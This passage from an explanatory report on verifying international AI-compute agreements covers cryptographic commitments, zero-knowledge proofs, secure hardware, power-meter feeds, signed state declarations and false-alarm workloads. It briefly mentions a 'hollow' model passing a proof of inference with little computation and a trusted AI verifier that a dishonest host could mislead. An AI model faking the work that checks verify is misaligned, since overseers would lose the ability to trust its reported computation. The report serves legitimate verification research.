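The random number stops the inspectorate from guessing the count. Without it, a computer could hash the same line with every count from zero to 200,000 in about a second and find the one that matched.

*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, by Philippe, Glaser and Felten, describes a scheme of this kind for North Korea's nuclear weapons. The United States wanted a complete declaration, but North Korea didn't want to hand over a list of targets. Under the scheme, North Korea would commit to the whole list at the start and reveal one site at a time as talks progressed. The idea builds on *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017), which covers how states could commit early to their warhead inventories.

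The scheme arranges the hashes in a tree. With four sites, the host hashes each entry, then hashes the results for sites 1 and 2 together and does the same for sites 3 and 4. It hashes these two combined hashes into a single top hash and publishes only that. To reveal site 4, it supplies that site's entry, the hash of site 3 and the combined hash of sites 1 and 2. Inspectors can then recompute the top hash, which proves that site 4 was on the original list without revealing anything about the other three.

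Philippe and colleagues also used the tree to check completeness. They laid a grid of 151,200 points, about a mile apart, over a map of North Korea and gave every point its own place in the tree, including empty ones. If American analysts suspected a building, they could send its coordinates, and North Korea would have to show whether the list included it. If it didn't, inspectors would visit. A grid with the same spacing over the 48 contiguous American states would have roughly five million points, and a computer could still hash them in seconds.

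Accelerator inventories change, so a host would need to commit again each week or month. Philippe and colleagues suggest that the host sign each new commitment together with the hash of the previous one, so that it cannot later change past commitments. Weekly commitments would total 52 fingerprints a year, less than two kilobytes before signatures.

A commitment shows only that the host has not changed its figure, because a host can commit to a false figure and later reveal it. The North Korean plan also assumed that nobody would move weapons between sites, and satellites might notice if anyone did. Accelerators are easier to move. A host could show inspectors 20,000 of them in one hall in March, then truck them to another hall for an inspection in April. If the committed entries included serial numbers, inspectors would find the duplicates once they had opened the entries for both halls.

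### Proving that a hidden total is under the limit

Hashes are no help with totals, because an inspectorate that holds fifty of them can't add up the numbers inside. Another kind of commitment, the Pedersen commitment, allows this. *Model-Free Privacy Preserving Power Flow Analysis in Distribution Networks* (2025), which uses it for electricity grids, gives the formula:

C(*x*, *r*) = *g*^*x* · *h*^*r*

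Here *x* is the secret number, *r* is a random number that hides it, and *g* and *h* are shared public values. Multiplying two commitments adds the secret numbers in their exponents, so the product is a commitment to the sum.

Suppose three sites hold 30,000, 25,000 and 40,000 accelerators, and the national limit is 100,000. The host sends a commitment to each site's count. The inspectorate multiplies these to get a commitment to the total, 95,000, though it can't read that number. It then divides *g*^100,000 by the result to get a commitment to the unused allowance of 5,000, which is also hidden. The host only has to prove that the unused allowance is not negative.

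A host can use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces somebody that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *Blockchain-Enabled Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Group Purchasing for Energy Plans* (2025) describes the basic step, which uses a function *f* that is hard to reverse and satisfies *f*(*a* + *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*). Suppose the host wants to prove that it knows the secret number behind *f*(7). It picks a random number, 20, and sends *f*(20). The inspectorate replies with a random challenge, 4. The host answers 20 + 4 × 7 = 48, and the inspectorate checks that *f*(48) = *f*(20) + 4*f*(7). The answer doesn't reveal the 7 because the inspectorate doesn't know the 20. A host that didn't know the 7 could not reliably answer a challenge it hadn't foreseen. Real systems use numbers with dozens of digits.

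To prove that the 5,000 is not negative, the host can write it in binary, commit to each digit, and use steps like this one to prove that every digit is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the committed number. A negative number can't pass this test. The host also has to prove that each site's count is not negative, because otherwise it could invent a site with −20,000 accelerators and bring a true total of 115,000 down to 95,000.

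*Bulletproofs* (Bünz, Bootle and colleagues, 2017) describes a very short proof of this kind, which takes 2 log₂(*n*) + 9 elements for a number of *n* binary digits. For 32 digits, enough for any count up to about four billion, that is 19 elements, or roughly 600 bytes. Several parties can also build a single proof together without showing each other their numbers, so rival cloud companies could jointly prove that their combined total was within the limit. Some other systems need a trusted setup, in which someone generates secret values that would allow forgery if they were not destroyed. This method needs no such setup, which helps because rival states could hardly agree on who should do it.

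### Letting a sealed machine do the sum

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that shields a program from the rest of the computer it runs on. Suppose both sides agree on a program that adds up 10,000 encrypted meter readings, compares the total with 800 MW and releases one word, "below" or "above". The processor signs a statement identifying the program it ran, so the inspectorate can check that it was the agreed one. Engineers call this "attestation", but unlike an attestation by a state, it covers only the software.

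Secure hardware is much more flexible than a zero-knowledge proof of a sum. A program running on it could check the raw readings for the regular pattern of training and release only a yes or no. *Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the same approach to safety tests of AI models, so that an auditor can check the results without exposing the model or the test data.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that a TEE is not designed to be secure against someone with physical access to the hardware, so cloud users must also trust the cloud company to guard the machines. Under a treaty, the host itself would be guarding them. A sealed program also cannot correct false data, such as GPU counters that the host has reset or forged, a risk that *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes as well.

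Ansari concludes that TEEs need more research before governments can rely on them to monitor AI accelerators. TEEs can leak information through their power use and timing, and if a cipher built into the hardware becomes obsolete, the hardware has to be replaced. Harack and colleagues propose a data center that both sides have inspected and that runs only computations that protect each side's secrets. The host would no longer have sole control of the machines, but the two sides would first have to build the data center and agree on who guards it.

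### What researchers have built so far

The published design closest to a private compute feed comes from carbon accounting. Man and colleagues designed a way for cloud customers to check the emissions a provider attributes to them. Those emissions equal the carbon intensity of the electricity times the data center's total energy use times the customer's share. If the intensity is 0.2 kg per kilowatt-hour, the site used 1 million kilowatt-hours and the customer's share is 3%, the customer's emissions are 6,000 kg. A meter signs its readings, and the provider proves that the signatures are valid and the multiplication is correct. The customer sees only the 6,000 kg total and a public key.

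The proof would be a few kilobytes long, but the example covers one reading and one customer, and Man and colleagues give no proving time. They expect a single proof over many meters to become unmanageable and are looking at ways to split it. They also concede that a provider could leave out some meters, which a state exceeding a limit would want to do.

*Zero-Knowledge Verification of Transaction Guides for P2P Energy Trading in Distribution Networks* (Kim, 2026) verifies a calculation that electricity companies use to guide energy trades between households. The proof was 806 bytes, and the system rejected attempts to use inconsistent inputs. However, Kim tested it on a small model network with 33 connection points and assumed that the underlying network data were authentic.

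Proving what accelerators computed takes far longer than proving a sum. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that it takes close to 15 minutes to produce a proof that a language model with 13 billion parameters processed one prompt. For fine-tuning models of between 3 and 13 billion parameters, a data center GPU needs two to four minutes to prove a single step, about 1,000 times as long as it needs to run the step. At two minutes a step, a job of 10,000 steps that normally takes about 20 minutes would need about two weeks of proving. Checking a proof takes seconds at most.

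The proofs are slow partly because they have to account for every intermediate value. A national total involves only a few thousand additions, though a proof that also checked every meter's signature would take more work. A proof of AI work may also show less than it seems to. Kimpson and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which a "hollow" model passed a proof of inference with little computation.

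*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device on the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. The device would hash everything that enters or leaves and send the inspectorate only the hashes, while the host stored the traffic on site. A splitter in the optical fibre would give the host a copy of whatever the inspectorate received, so the host could confirm that the device was sending nothing but hashes. When the inspectorate challenged a hash, the host would send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to the inspectors.

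Random sampling works for these records as it does for chips. If 0.1% of them were false, challenging 3,200 at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.999^3,200), however much traffic there was.

Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits a second. Other researchers have built similar hardware that runs at the higher speed. The design works only if data cannot leave the building except through the monitored cables.

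Secure hardware is already on sale, but according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), there is a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems, and there is no common standard for checking that different manufacturers' products are secure. Nobody seems to have published a proof covering thousands of working data center meters, or tested any of these designs against a state that controls the building.

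### What the inspectorate gives up

The less a feed carries, the less an inspectorate can compare with other evidence. If satellite images suggest that a site has doubled its cooling equipment, a monthly total for that site would support or contradict that evidence, but a national flag that still read "below" would not.

Errors also become harder to trace. If a later inspection shows that the flag should have read "above", inspectors would have to suspect all 10,000 meters, without any readings to compare. The host could commit to each meter's readings when it produces the flag, so that inspectors could check them later, but it would then have to store the readings safely and hand them over on request.

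Thresholds go out of date. Performance per chip has been growing about 1.6 times a year, so a cap of 100,000 accelerators would permit roughly four times as much computing power after three years. Counting in H100 equivalents would correct for better chips but not for better algorithms. Harack and colleagues assume that algorithms may improve fast enough to drastically increase what a given amount of compute can do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cautions that a state can verifiably meet a technical limit without the limit achieving its purpose. If the threshold changed, an inspectorate could recalculate three years of readings against the new one, but not 36 monthly flags that recorded only whether the old one was met.

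The main argument for raw data is that an inspectorate can't specify in advance everything it will need to notice. No agreed flag would have covered the suspicious improvement that followed data gaps at some Chinese power plants. Researchers showed only in 2026 that two power readings a second, taken outside a building, might reveal training inside it. If a state had sent only monthly totals until then, inspectors would have had no detailed readings to re-examine. This argument is especially strong in the first years of an agreement, when nobody knows how states will try to cheat.

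Raw data doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a problem, though. Staff at the THORP reprocessing plant had samples that pointed to the leak for months before noticing it. Keeping committed raw readings on site would let inspectors re-examine them later and expose far less in the meantime, but the inspectorate would depend on the host's cooperation when it most needed the data. Iran kept the recordings from its centrifuge workshops, and some never reached the IAEA. A host could lodge an encrypted copy abroad and keep the key. This would protect the data against destruction, but the host could still refuse to unlock it.

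*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests another compromise, in which a trusted AI system reads the sensitive data and releases only a harmless conclusion. The paper estimates that this could be feasible in one to four years. Such a system might notice patterns that nobody had written a rule for, but both sides would have to trust its judgement, and a dishonest host could plant data to mislead it.

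## Can a continuous feed replace a declaration signed by a state?

An inspectorate could receive authenticated readings from every declared data center in a country and use software to update the compute inventory every hour. The government's own declaration, which would arrive weeks after the date it describes, could then seem only to repeat figures the inspectorate already has. Published proposals don't seem to go as far as dropping the declaration, but the premises of the argument for dropping it are all at least partly true.

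### The case for replacement

A feed is current. It avoids most of the staleness that builds up between annual returns, at least at the sites it covers.

A continuous feed from power meters also removes forms that people fill in late or wrongly. By 31 May 2025, 83 states had declared chemical activities for 2024, and 14 of them had missed the March deadline, according to the OPCW. Tonga had still not sent its initial declaration. But somebody still has to record which meter covers which hall, which accelerators are there and how much power each one draws. If an operator replaces old accelerators with fewer, faster ones and nobody updates that record, the inventory becomes wrong while the power reading stays the same.

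A continuous feed also makes selective reporting harder, because a meter records every hour, while an official filling in an annual form can leave out an embarrassing month. The host can still be selective earlier, when the two sides decide where to put the meters.

Finally, a continuous record provides a baseline for detecting changes. If a hall has drawn 14 MW for six months and then draws 17 MW, somebody can ask why. But the baseline includes whatever was in the hall when recording began, so if the host had already hidden 2,000 extra accelerators there, their power draw would look normal.

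A feed is valuable for these reasons, but it can replace the declaration only if the government's signature adds nothing to the data, and that assumption is much harder to defend.

### Chips without a meter

A feed covers only the chips and buildings that a host has enrolled. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI data in which researchers traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million were in China and 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these as well, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. They could not rule out that a state had deliberately hidden a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents.

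A state hiding a data center might prefer to build it underground or in what looks like another kind of facility, rather than under water. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that few companies have experience building under water, though the possibility is much discussed and is the subject of *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026).

A signed declaration does not reveal such a site either, but it puts on record the government's claim that it has no other large sites. If an inspectorate then discovers one, it has caught the government in a false declaration. Under a feed alone, the inspectorate has found a building without a meter, and the government has never claimed that there were none. A treaty could close this gap by requiring states to enrol every large site, but to enrol a site, the government has to tell the inspectorate that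 it exists, which is itself a declaration.

Automatic records could help more with completeness if they started at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip entered a monitored facility, inspectors would need to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement began. The host would still have to supply a list for inspectors to check in that search.

### Ownership and purpose

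A meter that reads 80 MW doesn't show who owns the accelerators, who rents them or what they are computing. Negotiators would have to decide, for example, whether an American company's chips in Malaysia count toward Malaysia's total or America's. To apply that rule, the inspectorate needs somebody to state who owns the chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research institute RAND, therefore starts from two kinds of declaration, one of who owns large clusters of chips and one of how they use them. Inspectors then have four tasks:

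- They check that the declared work took place as described.
- They check that this work complied with the rules.
- They check that the declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
- They check that no large undeclared clusters exist.

A state that wants to cheat will do so where inspectors are least likely to catch it, so the whole system is roughly as strong as its weakest check. According to the paper, verifying a simple cap on chip ownership requires only declarations of ownership and a search for undeclared clusters. An inspectorate could verify that cap without a usage feed, but it would still need the declarations.

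A feed is most useful for finding undeclared work on declared clusters, and even there it needs a declaration to compare with. The paper gives this formula for the chip time that declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

An inspectorate needs the operator's declaration to estimate how much of the chip activity in a feed is unexplained. Suppose the feed shows 10,000 accelerators active for 720 hours, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the operator declares a training run of 8.64 × 10²⁴ operations. Each chip can do at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, about the peak of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. If the run achieved 40% of that peak, known as 40% utilisation, it accounts for 6 million chip-hours and leaves 1.2 million unexplained. At 33%, it accounts for all of them. Real utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%,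 so the inspectorate would have to assume a fairly efficient operator and accept some false alarms.

### What a state can be held to

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows what a signature makes possible. According to the OPCW's *Article I* page, Article IX lets members ask for clarification when they doubt that a state is complying. Under Article XII, *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, members can restrict the rights and privileges of a state that fails to correct a problem by the Executive Council's deadline, and they must refer particularly grave cases to the UN. India's National Authority CWC's *Information About the Convention* lists penalties among the possible measures.

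Members used these powers against Syria, which had declared its chemical weapons in 2013. In 2020 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria had used chemical weapons at Ltamenah in March 2017. According to the security news site HSToday, the Executive Council concluded that this use established "by direct implication" that Syria had not declared all its weapons. The Trench, a blog on chemical and biological weapons, reports that the Council gave Syria 90 days to submit a full declaration. Syria missed that deadline, and in April 2021 the members suspended its rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights.

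Because Syria had signed a list, the members could show that the list was false. Cameras at the declared depots would have recorded nothing about weapons kept elsewhere. But the penalty came almost eight years after the declaration, and it followed an attack rather than an audit. OPCW staff were still trying to clarify Syria's declarations in 2024 (OPCW, 2024). A signature gives other states grounds for a penalty but does little to make the penalty quick or effective.

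Late filing has even milder consequences. In 2007 the Executive Council asked all members to file on time and to warn the staff early of any difficulty. One state, Denmark, gave such a warning before the 2025 deadline, and it filed 16 days late. The staff sent every member a reminder in January and later contacted states whose returns seemed to be missing. Late declarations were still on the Council's agenda in March 2026 (OPCW, 2026).

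The IAEA also depends on other states for enforcement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* explains that the agency mainly reports apparent violations to the UN Security Council. Nuclear inspectors may presume that a state that refuses to cooperate is hiding something, and the paper suggests that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a violation.

Negotiators could agree that an unexplained interruption in the feed breaks the agreement, and that every reading counts as a statement by the host state. But a host accused of making a false statement could reply that the inspectorate supplied part of the instrument and that no official read the figure before it was sent. Neither rule would make a state answerable for a building without a meter, so its government would still have to declare which buildings exist.

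### Which layers of verification a feed serves

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six "layers" of verification, each a set of methods that could, if fully developed, carry out all four of the inspectors' tasks.

| Layer | How it works | What a feed could carry |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of their own work | The signed records |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips | Fingerprints of the traffic |
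| Analog sensors | Meters measure power, and trusted chips rerun samples of declared work | Power readings |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations in confidence | Nothing directly |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Nothing directly |
| National intelligence | Governments use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Nothing directly |

A feed could serve the three technical layers but would not complete them on its own, because ruling out hidden clusters also requires a way of tracing chips from the factory, or chips that stop working unless somebody renews their permission. The network device that Cankaya and colleagues propose addresses only two of the four tasks, which are checking declared work and looking for undeclared work on a known cluster.

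The technical layers are also the least ready. According to the RAND paper, states would probably be able to circumvent them until researchers make substantial progress, whereas the three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, excluding Microsoft's staff, and Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini lists 1,254. A state could still confine a violation to a small, closely watched group, and AI may reduce the number of people such work requires.

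A feed could help the witnesses indirectly by letting inspectors show a technician the declared figures for her own hall and ask whether they were right. The paper suggests protecting those who speak up by having employers regularly send relevant staff to an office guarded by the inspectorate, so that a visit would not identify anyone as a whistleblower.

### Inspections first or intelligence first

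*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical inspections can often substitute for technical methods that don't work yet, if governments have the political will to admit inspectors. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive, and remote video inspection as relatively established and intrusive mainly during installation.

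The drawback of inspections is the labour they require. Ansari considers them deployable now but notes that they cannot provide continuous monitoring. The nearest thing to an exception came under a 1987 missile treaty, when thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Stationing thirty inspectors at each of 200 data centers would take 6,000 people, compared with the OPCW's roughly 100 inspectors.

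Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, come closest to recommending a feed as the primary layer of monitoring. They would continuously monitor power-grid data, chip exports, patterns of cloud use and voluntary telemetry, and still send inspectors to investigate anomalies. They examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other directly. These data show what inspectorates have used, which is weaker evidence of what would work for chips.

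Nobody seems to propose relying on intelligence alone, but several researchers give it a large role. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) separates methods that need little or no access to the suspected state from those that need its permission. A feed needs that permission, unlike a satellite or an informant. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* provides for interviews with cooling technicians and hardware vendors as well as AI researchers, and uses location tracking through chip firmware only as a supplement. But a government may be unwilling to share its intelligence, and other states may not believe its claims without seeing the evidence.

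### Five designs and five troubles

The table compares ways of keeping an inventory, from a yearly paper return to a feed with no signature.

| Design | Late report | Hidden site | Removed chips | False meter | Cut feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual, paper | Staff notice by hand | A false signature, if somebody finds the site | No sign for up to a year | No meter | No feed |
| Annual, electronic | The portal can flag it the next day | Same as paper | Same as paper | No meter | No feed |
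| Event-driven notices | Silence may mean no change | A seller's notice may name an unknown buyer | A buyer's notice may expose the move | No meter | No feed |
| Feed plus quarterly signature | Readings continue for known sites | A false signature, if somebody finds the site | Power falls, if the chips were running | The reading may conflict with the signed count | The last signed count remains |
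| Feed alone | No report is due | No statement to prove false | Power falls, but nobody has stated the number of chips | Little to compare it with | Only old readings remain |

None of the designs finds a hidden site, so all of them need outside evidence. The paper return's one real advantage is that it has no meter to falsify or disconnect. Adding a feed creates those two problems but gives faster warning of removed chips.

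Combining the feed with a quarterly signed return works best overall. If a return arrives late, the feed still shows growth at known sites. If the feed stops, the inspectorate still has a recent count that a government has vouched for. Neither helps much with spare chips in a storeroom, which inspectors would have to seal or count.

### 240 alarms a day

Suppose an inspectorate receives hourly readings from 10,000 points, and 0.1% of the readings are wrong in a way that raises an alarm:

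10,000 × 24 × 0.001 = 240 false alarms a day

If an analyst needs half an hour to clear each of the 240 daily alarms, that is 120 hours of work a day, or 15 eight-hour shifts. Since one person works about 220 days a year, the inspectorate would need about 25 analysts for this alone. Visiting a site after each alarm would take 87,600 trips a year. By comparison, Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the IAEA's workload at about 3,000 verification activities a year.

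The larger danger is that staff would stop taking alarms seriously, as operators did at the THORP reprocessing plant. If one real violation a month raised an alarm, it would be one of about 7,200 alarms that month. That figure assumes a 0.1% error rate, which may be optimistic. At the roughly 3% rate of Rahman and Tajdari's training classifier, there would be 7,200 false alarms a day.

One simple filter ignores any alarm that does not last two hours. Many false alarms would last longer than that, because a broken meter usually stays broken. If the average fault lasted six hours, the 240 bad readings a day would come from about 40 faults, most of which would still raise an alarm. The filter would work much better if errors were independent, since two in a row at the same point would then occur about once every four days (240,000 × 0.001² = 0.24 a day). Even with longer faults, grouping the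 readings by fault would reduce the work to 20 hours a day, enough work for four or five analysts.

A second meter on the same cable is a better way to filter out false readings. If the meters failed independently, both would be wrong in the same hour only about once every four days. When they disagreed, the inspectorate could send a repair request instead of an accusation. This doubles the number of meters, and a power cut or network failure would still affect both.

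A host that knows a filter's rules could also use them to avoid detection. For example, it could evade the two-hour rule by running undeclared chips in alternate hours, though this would halve their output. The inspectorate could counter this by keeping some rules secret and checking a random sample of the readings that passed. AI agents might eventually do the initial sorting, although *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says it is unclear when they will be reliable enough.

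### A combined design

In a combined design, the feed would supply the measurements, and the government would sign a declaration covering what meters cannot measure. The numbers below illustrate how this could work for 200 sites with 10,000 measuring points. No inspectorate has tested these numbers.

Every hour, each meter sends the average power for its hall, the result of a self-test and the condition of its seal. Modules from the host and the inspectorate both sign the message. The detailed readings stay on site, and the host sends only a fingerprint of them. Owners report deliveries, transfers and losses of chips to the registry within seven days.

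Every quarter, a named official has 30 days to sign a declaration. It lists every site, the accelerators in each hall by type, the spares in storage, the owners and the largest tenants. The official also uses it to explain each interruption in the feed and to state that the country has no other site above an agreed size. The software can fill in most of the list from the registry, but the official has to confirm it, even if nothing has changed.

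Queries start automatically when the readings and the signed list disagree. Suppose a hall has 10,000 declared accelerators at 1.4 kW each, so its equipment should draw at most 14 MW. If both meters show 16 MW for two hours, the extra 2 MW could power about 1,400 more accelerators, and the operator and the national authority have 72 hours to explain. A drop has to last longer before it triggers a query, because chips are often idle. If the reading stays at 11.2 MW for a week, about 2,000 accelerators may have been removed, and an inspector can ask for a live video tour and choose which racks to see. If 2,000 of the 10,000 positions are empty, a random check of 14 positions has a 96% chance of finding at least one empty one.

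Satellite images, suppliers' records, whistleblowers and other states' export notices can also start a query. Automatic triggers, once agreed, matter politically because no government has to make the accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states have historically not requested formal challenge inspections when the violator had a powerful ally.

**Gaps** in the feed count according to their length:

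| Length of gap | Power the inspectorate records | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 24 hours | Average of the hours before and after | The operator logs the cause |
| 1 to 7 days | The hall's full capacity | The operator sends manual readings and an explanation |
| 7 to 21 days | The hall's full capacity | Inspectors may visit at 48 hours' notice |
| More than 21 days | The hall's full capacity | The earlier count lapses, and inspectors recount the chips |

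Short gaps that add up to more than 72 hours in a quarter count as one long gap. A meter that no one had tampered with and that failed 0.1% of the time would lose about two hours a quarter, so it would rarely trigger this rule. If the agreement does not cap compute or power, the visit is the main deterrent.

Inspectors visit after a long gap, after an unanswered query, or when outside evidence points to an undeclared building. They also visit sites at random. Visiting 50 of the 200 sites at random each quarter would take 200 visits a year and give every site a 68% chance of at least one. At the IAEA's rate of about 2.3 verification activities per facility, the total would be around 460 a year, which leaves about 260 for visits with a specific cause.

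If a visit does not settle the matter, the inspectorate can escalate in the way *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes. It can concentrate its checks on the suspicious site, then ask for more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows and, in an extreme case, demand that the host switch off some clusters during the investigation. The paper also suggests partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a state cannot combine many small, deniable violations into a large one.
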